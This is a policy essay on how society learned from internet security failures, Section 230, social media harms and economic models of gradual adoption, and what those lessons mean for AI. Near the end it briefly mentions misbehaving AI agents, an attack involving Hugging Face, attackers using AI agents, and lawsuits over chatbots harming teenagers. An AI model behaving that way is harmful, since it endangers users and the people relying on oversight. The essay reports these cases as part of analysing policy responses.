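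That morning about 50 people met to review what had happened. They concluded that programmers who happened to know each other had stopped the worm, with no institution in charge, and recommended a permanent crisis centre. On 6 December the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later called the CERT Coordination Center. Accounts differ on what prompted it. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) dates the agreement to set up the team to 14 November, when a DARPA official ran into the head of a Carnegie Mellon institute. Spafford credits a second break-in on 29 November, which led the military to cut its network off from the civilian one. Both could be right if the second incident sped up an existing plan.

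DARPA could act within five weeks partly because CERT's role was limited. CERT passed on warnings and coordinated repairs, but it couldn't compel anyone to act, and at first it served only two of the networks that made up the internet. Prosecutors could charge Morris under an existing computer crime statute, and a jury convicted him in January 1990. The Philippines had no such law in 2000, so it couldn't prosecute the author of the ILOVEYOU virus.

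### Microsoft changes how it writes software

In 2001 two more worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. After Nimda, the consultancy Gartner advised affected businesses to consider switching to a competitor, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to act. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff that security and reliability now came first. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes this decision to these attacks and ILOVEYOU.

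Microsoft also had guidance ready, because one of its security engineers, Michael Howard, had just co-written a book on secure programming. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), he recalls giving Gates a copy after a meeting in December 2001 and hearing the following Monday that Gates had loved it. In February 2002, according to eWeek, Microsoft took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training.

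The next two worms, Slammer in January 2003 and Blaster that August, still did more damage than those of 2001, as BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) acknowledges in an otherwise proud insider's account. Microsoft had already published patches for the flaws they used, six months earlier in Slammer's case, but many customers hadn't installed them. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, so a fix within 12 hours, impressive in 1988, would have come far too late.

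Microsoft therefore had to prevent more of the flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process Microsoft adopted. Engineers work out during design how someone might attack a product, scan the code for errors as they write it, and review and test it for security. According to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*, the first versions of this process took shape in late 2003, about fifteen years after the Morris worm. In 2004 the company also turned on the Windows firewall by default, which protected people who didn't know about worms.

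### Making stolen data visible

Data theft is harder to notice than a worm, because copying a customer database leaves it unchanged. In April 2002 hackers got into a payroll database covering about 265,000 California state employees, including legislators. The employees heard about it only weeks later. By September the state had passed a law requiring organisations to tell Californians when somebody had obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as their social security numbers. The law took effect in July 2003.

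California's law requiring companies to notify residents of data breaches made poor security embarrassing, even though it didn't set security standards. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that fraudsters had bought personal records from it. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required it to. Officials elsewhere demanded the same for their residents, and the company eventually notified about 145,000 people. Many states passed similar laws that year, although the last two did so only in 2018.

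These laws seem to have helped modestly. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted the laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. California's newer requirement that AI developers report incidents is similar, but the reports go to officials rather than to the people affected.

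### Whether security improved

Spafford thought in 2003 that computer scientists had learned almost nothing. About one new virus appeared each month in 1988, and more than ten each day by 2003. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Morris had used one in 1988. Spafford also judged CERT's impact "questionable", because it often published warnings weeks after volunteers had circulated them by email. The internet had also become easier to infect. The Morris worm could run on only two kinds of machine, while by 2003 most computers ran Windows and most of their owners had no technical training.

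His verdict came at a low point, just before Microsoft's changes could show results. Worms like Blaster later became rare, and breaking into an up-to-date device became expensive. In 2019 a company that trades in ways to break into devices offered up to $2.5 million for one that could take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything.

But attackers found other methods. The WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before, and many criminals now trick people instead of attacking software. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, up from about $68 million in 2004. Much of that growth comes from better reporting and from more money and business being online. Software probably became much harder to attack while attackers as a group roughly kept up. That was still a considerable achievement,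 since people came to trust the internet with their banking.

Defenders could repair these failures quickly for several reasons. Attacks were frequent enough for the same people to get practice responding to them, and a crashed computer was an obvious sign that something was wrong. Each attack did limited damage, so defenders had time to prepare for the next one. Engineers usually knew how to close a hole once they had found it, and after 1988 someone was responsible for distributing the fix. Repair was much slower where one of these conditions was missing, as with the customers who never installed patches.

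### Spam and tracking

Junk email and the tracking of people across websites did little harm to any one person. If 100 million people each spend 20 seconds a day deleting junk email, together they lose more than 550,000 hours each day, but few of them will sue or write to a legislator over 20 seconds.

| Harm | Early sign | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | Morris worm, November 1988 | CERT, December 1988 | 1 month |
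| Insecure Windows software | Code Red, July 2001 | Microsoft halts work for training, February 2002 | 7 months |
| Secret data breaches | California payroll theft, April 2002 | Notification law in force, July 2003 | 15 months |
| Spam | Mass advertising on Usenet discussion groups, April 1994 | CAN-SPAM Act in force, January 2004 | Almost 10 years |
| Tracking on the web | Press reports about cookies, February 1996 | GDPR applies, May 2018 | 22 years |

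The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly security adapted, because opening an office or training staff is easier than passing a law. Programmers still write buffer overflows, so the first row would have no end date if it measured the time until they stopped.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 was also weak. It banned false sender information and required advertisers to stop emailing people who asked them to, but it let them send the first email without consent. It overrode a California law, due to take effect the same day, that would have required that consent. Spam made up about half of all email when Congress passed the act and more than 80 per cent five years later.

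Spam filters did more than the law to make email usable. Spam did little harm to each recipient, but email providers had to store and carry billions of messages and risked losing customers, so they had both a reason and the means to act. By contrast, many of the companies best placed to stop tracking made their money from the advertising that depended on it.

Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, before most Europeans were online, but national regulators enforced it lightly. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, and it applied from 25 May 2018, 76 months later. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses are now planned to take 79 months. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but its early effect on tracking was modest. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott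 Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites shared data with about 15 per cent fewer outside technology firms just after the GDPR took effect, but the number had crept back up by the end of the year. The United States still has no general federal privacy law.

### Section 230, a rule that came early

Congress acted much faster on liability for what people post online. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's allegedly defamatory post. Prodigy had advertised that it screened its message boards, so the court treated it like a newspaper. An earlier ruling had found that CompuServe, a competitor that didn't screen posts, was not liable. An online service could therefore protect itself by never removing anything.

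Less than nine months later, in February 1996, Congress removed that incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Online services would not count as the publishers of what their users wrote, and could remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable. Fewer than one in five Americans were online at the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117* (2026) describes the law's two sponsors as optimistic that the internet could largely regulate itself.

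The committee's analysis is mostly a case against the law, and the committee's chair co-wrote the resolution it supports, but the cases it collects are real. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for false posts that brought a man death threats, even though he had repeatedly reported them. The judges feared that services would otherwise constantly have to choose between deleting lawful speech and being sued. Later courts followed that reasoning in cases that had little to do with defamation. In one, a man's former partner used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send hundreds of strangers to the man's home and workplace.

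Defenders of Section 230 can point out that it solved the problem Congress faced. A search engine or a small forum could not have checked every page or post, and many might never have started if any of those pages or posts could bring a lawsuit. The law also let companies experiment with moderation when nobody knew how to do it well. Some of its critics concede that repeal could backfire. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) reports that members of both parties criticised the law at a Senate hearing in March 2026 but mostly stopped short of supporting full repeal. It also reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that platforms would censor more to avoid being sued.

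Part of the case against the law is that Congress fixed an early guess in place. In 1996 there were no large social networks or recommendation algorithms, and companies have since built businesses worth trillions of dollars on the assumption that the law will stay. Congress made its first significant exception in 2018, for services that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking, but even that has been hard to use because it requires proof that the service knew. A bipartisan bill from ten senators would repeal the whole section after two years, to force a negotiation over its replacement.

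Section 230 slowed the discovery of harms as well as the response to them. The law professor Mary Graw Leary told Congress that courts usually dismiss Section 230 cases at the outset, before the victims' lawyers can demand internal documents. What companies knew about a danger then stays secret unless a whistleblower or a congressional investigation reveals it. The lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers led to new safety features within days or weeks, which suggests that a credible threat of liability can bring quick changes. According to the committee, AI companies have begun to argue in court that Section 230 covers what their chatbots write. If judges agreed, one of the quicker ways of learning from AI harms would largely disappear.

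Section 230 seems to have been a sensible response to the Prodigy ruling, but one that should have had an expiry date. The courts are partly at fault because they read it more broadly than its text required. But if Congress had been required to renew the law every ten years, defenders of the broad reading would have had to win the argument again in 2006 and 2016, when there was much better evidence about the harms. An early AI law could include an expiry date with little downside.

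### What carries over to AI

Governments could respond to the attack on Hugging Face as DARPA did to the Morris worm, since both incidents did limited damage and had a known culprit within days. A centre that collects reports of misbehaving AI agents and circulates fixes would need money and a host but no new law, and it could open in weeks. Its fixes would be less dependable than CERT's, because a software patch closes a particular hole for good, while retraining a model usually only makes the bad behaviour rarer.

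The internet's engineers also had time to practise. CERT had been running for more than six years before the network opened fully to commerce, and most early victims were universities and laboratories with their own programmers. Generative AI, by contrast, reached almost half of working-age Americans within two years of ChatGPT's release. Releasing new systems to smaller groups first would restore some of that practice time, but slower growth in capability alone would not.

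The biggest difference between the early internet and AI is how quickly the threat changes. Morris used a buffer overflow in 1988, and so did the author of Slammer in 2003. The network had grown enormously and attacks spread far faster, but a programmer who had learned the lesson of 1988 would still have prevented the attack of 2003. Microsoft could therefore take fifteen years to change its habits and still find the change worthwhile. Attackers who use AI agents, as many did in 2026, get more capable tools with each new generation of models, so a defence that takes even three years to become standard may protect against systems that nobody uses any more. Slower progress in capability would help, because the lessons of one failure would stay useful for longer.

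Extra time would probably help much less with harms like tracking. Europe had a privacy law before most of its people were online and still needed more than twenty years to get one that companies feared. Two or three more years would have changed little unless someone with the power to stop the tracking also had a reason to do so.

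## Social media: two decades from launch to age limits

Like the harm from web tracking, any harm from social media is spread thinly over many people, and researchers still disagree about how large it is. Social media may be the closest precedent for consumer AI, because a few companies gave most of a generation a new product before anyone had studied its effects.

### From launch to the first alarms, 2004 to 2017

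Mark Zuckerberg opened Facebook to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. The share of American adults who used social media rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Teenagers' use changed most when they got smartphones, which let them look at social media in bed instead of waiting for the family computer. About a quarter of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2011, and nearly three-quarters did by 2015.

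The only age limit came from a privacy law that Congress passed in 1998, before any of these companies existed. It required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data on children under 13. Most social media companies found it easier to ban under-13s, and enforced the ban by asking for a date of birth.

Early researchers were mostly interested in friendship and privacy. Nicole Ellison, Charles Steinfield and Cliff Lampe reported in 2007 that students who used Facebook intensively had more useful acquaintances, and suggested that it might particularly help those with low self-esteem. In 2013, Ethan Kross and colleagues texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks and found that they tended to feel worse after using Facebook. Wider alarm began in 2017, when Facebook already had two billion users and the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in The Atlantic whether smartphones had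 destroyed a generation.

### A natural experiment at American colleges

Unhappy people may use social media more, so a correlation between use and unhappiness is weak evidence that one causes the other. Much better evidence comes from the way Facebook first spread. Before Facebook opened to the public, users needed an email address from a college it had admitted, and it admitted colleges in batches. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had just received Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it.

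Braghieri and colleagues estimated Facebook's effect on students by comparing changes at colleges that had just got it with changes over the same period at colleges that hadn't. For example, if the share of students who feel hopeless rose by five percentage points at a college with Facebook and by three at one without it, the estimated effect would be two points. This assumes that both colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers used launch dates for 775 colleges and more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health between 2000 and 2008. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so they could only compare whole colleges. That matters little, because about 85 per cent of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

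Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect other researchers have found for losing a job. By the paper's conversion to a clinical scale, the share of students with depression rose from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect grew with longer exposure, at least over the first few semesters. It was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that they compared their social lives unfavourably with other people's. Students showed their drinking on Facebook at the time, and its arrival changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs.

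The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the true effect could be a quarter of the published figure or nearly double it. Facebook also admitted selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. However, the early and late colleges showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, and the effect fell only to 0.077 when the researchers allowed each batch of colleges its own trend. Colleges volunteered for the survey, about 37 per cent of students responded, and they reported their own symptoms.

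The paper attributes about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019 to Facebook. This is its most quoted figure and its weakest, because the estimate assumes that the effect stayed the same for fifteen years, although Facebook itself changed, and that the effect doesn't build up with use, an assumption the paper's own results make doubtful.

### Why the answer took sixteen years

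Facebook had admitted most American colleges by the end of 2005, which ended the comparison between colleges with and without access. The survey responses needed for a first estimate therefore existed by about 2006, but the paper did not appear until November 2022.

The availability of statistical methods explains little of this gap. Economists had been making this kind of comparison since at least the early 1990s. Braghieri and colleagues got their headline figure from the older method, and also used techniques from around 2020 to show that the effect grew over time.

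Getting the data was harder. The researchers worked out the launch dates for 675 of the colleges from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest colleges. The association that owns the survey then had to match those dates to its own records and remove anything that could identify a college. Collecting the dates would have been easier in 2006, when anyone could have written them down.

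Facebook could have learned the answer before anyone else. It knew every launch date and how often each student logged in, and it could have added a few survey questions of its own. No law required it to investigate, and a bad result would have embarrassed the company.

The evidence probably came late mainly because hardly anybody was asking whether social media harmed mental health. Major depressive episodes among Americans aged 18 to 23 rose by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2018, so in 2006 there was no trend yet to explain. Economists began using Facebook's college launches to study other outcomes only in the late 2010s. Someone who looked into the question in 2008 could probably have published a rough answer before Instagram launched in October 2010.

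### The dispute over cause

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media "rewired" childhood between about 2010 and 2015 and are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. He points out that the rise began at about the same time in several rich countries and was steepest among girls, who use social media more than boys do. He also argues that experiments on individuals miss much of the harm, because a girl who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with her friends, whereas if the whole class gave it up, they might all meet in person. Braghieri's paper is especially useful to him because it measured the effects on entire colleges.

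Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a Nature review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small or mixed ones. In her view, young people who already have problems use social media more, and Haidt's account distracts from other causes, such as poverty and violence. Some of the best evidence on this side comes from Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. In 2019, he and Amy Orben analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. He and Matti Vuorre compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with the well-being of nearly a million people, and found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread. In December 2023, a committee of the American National Academies concluded that the research did not show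 that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions. If half of a group of students had Facebook and half did not, an effect of 0.085 standard deviations would explain about 0.2 per cent of the variation in their mental health, less than the 0.4 per cent that Orben and Przybylski considered too small to justify a change of policy. Yet by the paper's conversion, the same effect means 20,000 more depressed students in every million. An average effect that is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people can still matter when nearly everyone is exposed.

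Detecting small effects also takes large experiments. A trial would need about 4,300 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, and many trials of giving up social media had only a few hundred. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and the same period without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram improvement came mainly from women under 25. But everyone in the study was an adult, and an election campaign is an unusual time to study social media use. Orben and colleagues in Bradford planned a trial with about 4,000 pupils for autumn 2026, more than 22 years after Facebook's launch.

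On this evidence, social media probably does a little harm on average and more to some young women. No one has proven that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression, and the 72-country study is strong evidence against any claim that it harms people everywhere.

### Disclosures and laws, 2021 to 2025

Governments acted before researchers agreed. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. In one, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure came from asking teenagers what they thought harmed them, which is much weaker evidence than the college comparison. But it showed that the company had been worried in private, and politicians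 reacted to that far more than they had to any academic paper. Facebook suspended its plans for a children's Instagram within two weeks of the first article.

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory warning that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. The advisory put the burden of proof on the product, much as the 1938 drug law did, but it was not legally binding. It cited Braghieri's paper, and *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the Facebook in that study had no content feed and no general photo sharing.

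The European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors since August 2023. Britain first proposed its Online Safety Act in April 2019, and the act's duties to protect children took effect 75 months later, in July 2025.

Australia moved much faster. Its parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the limit took effect on 10 December 2025. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but doesn't penalise children or parents. The premier of South Australia had already begun work on a state law after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something about it. More than 140 experts signed a letter calling a ban too blunt.

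### Australia's first results

The main official evidence so far is *Early days, early insights* (2026), for which Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the age limit took effect and again about three months later. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the Commissioner's figures for social media use with or without an account.

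| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

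Platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by then, according to Social Media Today. That number can be large despite a fall of only ten percentage points, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. About half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Children were also using messaging services and online games more often than before.

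Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, which neither supports nor undermines Haidt's argument. If one child in ten gave up an account and each improved by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average would improve by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, too little for a survey of about 1,000 families to detect.

Australia also applied the limit to every child on the same day, so researchers can't compare children under the limit with others still waiting for it. The children in the second survey were also a few months older and in a different part of the school year. A smaller study in the British Medical Journal partly addressed these problems by including teenagers too old for the limit. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), the study followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent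 of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, so the limit may have had a somewhat larger effect than the fall alone suggests.

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had begun to advance similar laws by June 2026, a month before the regulator published its first results. Australia plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Its High Court heard two challenges in November, one from a rights group that says the limit restricts young people's political communication and one from the online forum Reddit. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) quotes a mother who fears social media but thinks the ban will leave children ignorant of how to use it safely. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026)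 was written for a university that has published research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at first use may matter as much as restricting access. Australia's law must be independently reviewed by the end of 2027.

### The American trials of 2026

American courts also held the companies liable in the same period. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) calls the verdict a landmark for campaigners. The plaintiff, by then a young woman, had sued over the design of the products, which helped her get past Section 230. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July.

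A much larger case ended in August, a week into another trial in California, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Meta will also cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours and check ages more rigorously. The lawsuit came from an investigation that followed the newspaper reports of 2021 (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so almost five years passed between the leak of the documents and Meta's agreement to change the product.

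The settlement costs Meta about one month of its 2025 revenue. According to the summary of the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the settlement's reforms depend on similar action by TikTok and YouTube. This condition suggests that Meta feared losing teenagers to competitors if it changed alone.

These cases don't settle the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one person, and the settlement ended another case before a jury reached a verdict. The companies also haven't lost every case. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

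### Time, habit and a changing product

Society had enough time to respond to social media, as it did with asbestos, though people who want slower AI progress often cite social media as a case in which it needed more. The survey data went unused for most of the years between 2006 and 2017, and society began to respond when particular people acted, for example by copying documents or writing a popular book.

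If Odgers and Przybylski are right, however, legislators who waited for good evidence were sensibly cautious, and Australia adapted to a danger it had overestimated. Nobody yet knows which of these laws are good, so the history can't show that time alone fails to produce good laws.

Wide adoption made change harder. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August that the company put profit before safety because it makes no money from people who step away from the product. Users' habits are also hard to change, partly because their friends use the same platforms. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. But many of those using it would have preferred that nobody had it, and on average the students would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves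 included, to give it up.

A habit of this kind can weaken quickly if people expect others to change too. In Australia, the share of children who thought their peers without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent in three months, even though most children with accounts had kept them. Adoption therefore entrenches a product less than the $59 figure suggests, as long as someone can set a rule for the whole group.

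Social media also kept changing while researchers studied it. Facebook added its feed in 2006 and the "like" button in 2009, Instagram launched in 2010, and TikTok's algorithmic video feed spread worldwide from 2018. Vuorre and Przybylski's figures on 72 countries end in 2019, so they provide almost no evidence about TikTok. When Murthy cited the college study, the version of Facebook it described had been gone for about seventeen years.

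Findings about how social media causes harm stayed useful for longer than estimates of the harm's size. Braghieri and colleagues concluded that students using Facebook in 2005 compared themselves unfavourably with their peers, and in 2019 Meta's researchers had much the same worry about Instagram. AI products change faster, so a study of why a chatbot makes some users lonelier may stay useful for longer than an estimate of how many it affects.

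### Whether slower adoption would have helped

If social media had spread half as fast, fewer children would have used it before anyone understood it, and the companies would have had less revenue to defend. But people would not necessarily have learned more. When adoption rises gradually across a whole country, researchers can compare users with non-users for years, but most non-users have chosen not to use the product and may differ from users in many other ways.

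Facebook's college launches were informative because adoption, though fast, was uneven. Nearly all the students at one college joined within weeks while those at another couldn't join at all, and students had no say in the order. But Facebook reached the remaining colleges so soon that Braghieri and colleagues could reliably follow the effect for only two semesters after launch. Facebook had to stagger the launches anyway because it didn't have enough servers. If it had spread them over five years instead of two, the researchers could have followed students through an entire degree. Choosing the order of colleges at random would also have removed most of the doubt about selective colleges going first.

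A staggered launch would have made students at the last colleges wait years for something most of them wanted, and for little reason if the harm is as small as the critics think. Staggering also works poorly for harms that take longer to appear than the last group is willing to wait.

Few AI companies have launched a product this way. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on a single day, so researchers could not compare colleges or towns that had it with ones still waiting for it. A developer could introduce a new feature, such as a companion with a long memory, in some randomly chosen cities six months before others, and let outside researchers survey people in both groups.

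Age limits are now spreading the way Facebook once did. If Britain, France and the other countries introduce theirs at different times, children in the later countries can serve as a comparison group for those in the earlier ones. For that to work, each government would have to start surveying children before its limit takes effect, using the same questions as Australia's regulator.

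## Whether learning comes from elapsed time or from use

Researchers could learn from Facebook's college launches because some students were using the site while others were still waiting for it. A government that influences how fast AI spreads faces a similar choice for a whole country. Slow adoption lets people discover harms before many are affected if they learn about them as time passes, whatever the level of use (*learning by waiting*). But if they learn only from real use (*learning by use*), slow adoption also delays the knowledge.

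Economists have modelled both cases. Some conclude that AI should take decades to spread through the economy, while others conclude that it should sometimes spread even where it seems slightly more likely to hurt than to help. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about learning.

### What waiting is worth

The idea that waiting has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop now or later but not restore afterward.

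For example, suppose a government can dam a valley today or in ten years. A dam built today would earn $10 million in the first decade. After that, a dam has a 60 per cent chance of earning a further $100 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $80 million, because the valley may turn out to contain something valuable. Building today is therefore worth $38 million on average (10 + 60 − 32). If the government waits until it knows what the valley contains, it builds only in the good case, which is worth $60 million on average. It should therefore wait, even though building today would be profitable on average.

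A government that ignored what it would learn would value waiting at only $28 million, and would build the dam. The $32 million it left out is the *option value* of waiting, which economists often call "quasi-option value". Irreversible projects can still be worth building now. If the dam earned more than $32 million in its first decade, the government should build it today. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused the value of waiting with the whole case for preservation.

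Waiting helps here only because the government can't undo the dam and will learn more in the meantime. If it could remove the dam for free, it would do best to build at once and take the dam down if the news was bad. It would also have no reason to wait if it weren't going to learn anything. The OECD likewise treats uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information as necessary for option value.

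Fisher and Hanemann also saw that the source of the information matters. An oil company usually has to drill a few wells to find out whether a field is worth developing, so uncertainty about the oil is a reason to start drilling. But biologists can study a valley's plants whether or not anybody builds a dam, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were more like the dam case. They added that such information rarely arrives without somebody paying for research. Britain, for example, went a long time without surveying its asbestos workers.

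### Why the best adoption may be gradual

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that haven't switched are safe, but some of those that have can't go back. Their example is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

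Society starts with some probability that a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic with every year in which none happens. In symbols,

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*),

where *t* is time in years, *μ* is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting probability at 20 per cent and *λ* at 0.05, so that a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average. After 10 quiet years the probability falls to 13 per cent, after 20 years to 8 per cent, and after 40 years to 3 per cent. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't appear in the equation, so this is pure learning by waiting.

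A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the loss it risks:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [ *Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ]

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the yearly rates at which they improve. The new technology produces *αQ*ₙ in the sector, where *α* measures how well it suits the sector's work. After a disaster it also does damage of *δQ*ₙ a year for as long as the sector uses it. The chance that the sector can't switch back is *η*, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μλη* is the chance per year that a disaster happens and traps the sector in the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being trapped over all later years, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the new technology's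 damage exceeds its output.

In one example, the two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and half of the sectors could not switch back. Consider a sector in which the damage would be three times the output. In year 30, switching would gain the sector 0.20 times the old technology's yearly output, but the risk would cost it 0.29, so it should wait. By year 40 the gain has grown to 0.27 and the cost of the risk has fallen to 0.19, so it should have switched. The more a sector has to lose, the later it should switch, so the best adoption is gradual. Adoption should also speed up as the fear of a disaster fades.

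### Why faster improvement can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman compared this case with one in which the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year. In both, they let the possible damage range from one to five times a sector's output. The table shows the share of sectors that, according to their formula, should be using the technology by each year.

| Year | Improves 2.6% a year | Improves 3.8% a year |
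|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

In the first two decades, the faster technology should spread slightly more, because it is more useful. After that it should spread much more slowly. By year 40, the sector with threefold damage would gain about four times as much from the faster technology as from the slower one, but lose about nine times as much to the risk.

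This happens partly because the damage grows as the technology improves. An AI system that writes better also writes better disinformation, so a trapped sector suffers more each year. At 2.6 per cent growth, a loss that starts at $1 a year adds up to about $71 in today's money, and at 3.8 per cent it adds up to $500. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the technology's benefits then lie far in the future and society loses only a small part of them by starting a few years late.

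The result depends heavily on these assumptions. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), instead of letting it grow with quality, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The large effect at 3.8 per cent also depends on the assumption that a trapped sector stays trapped for ever. That may be too pessimistic for a school, which could probably get rid of a bad chatbot within ten years, even if doing so was painful.

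The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for AI. The speed of learning is especially uncertain. They assume that a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, so five years without one lower the estimated probability that a disaster is coming from 20 per cent to 16 per cent. If the average were two years, the same five years would lower it to 2 per cent.

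Firms would adopt too early if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose sector would suffer damage worth four times its output expects to bear only half of that damage. The last sectors would switch after about 30 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one, instead of 43 and 59. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use more heavily in dangerous sectors, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until more time has passed without a disaster.

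### When people learn only from use

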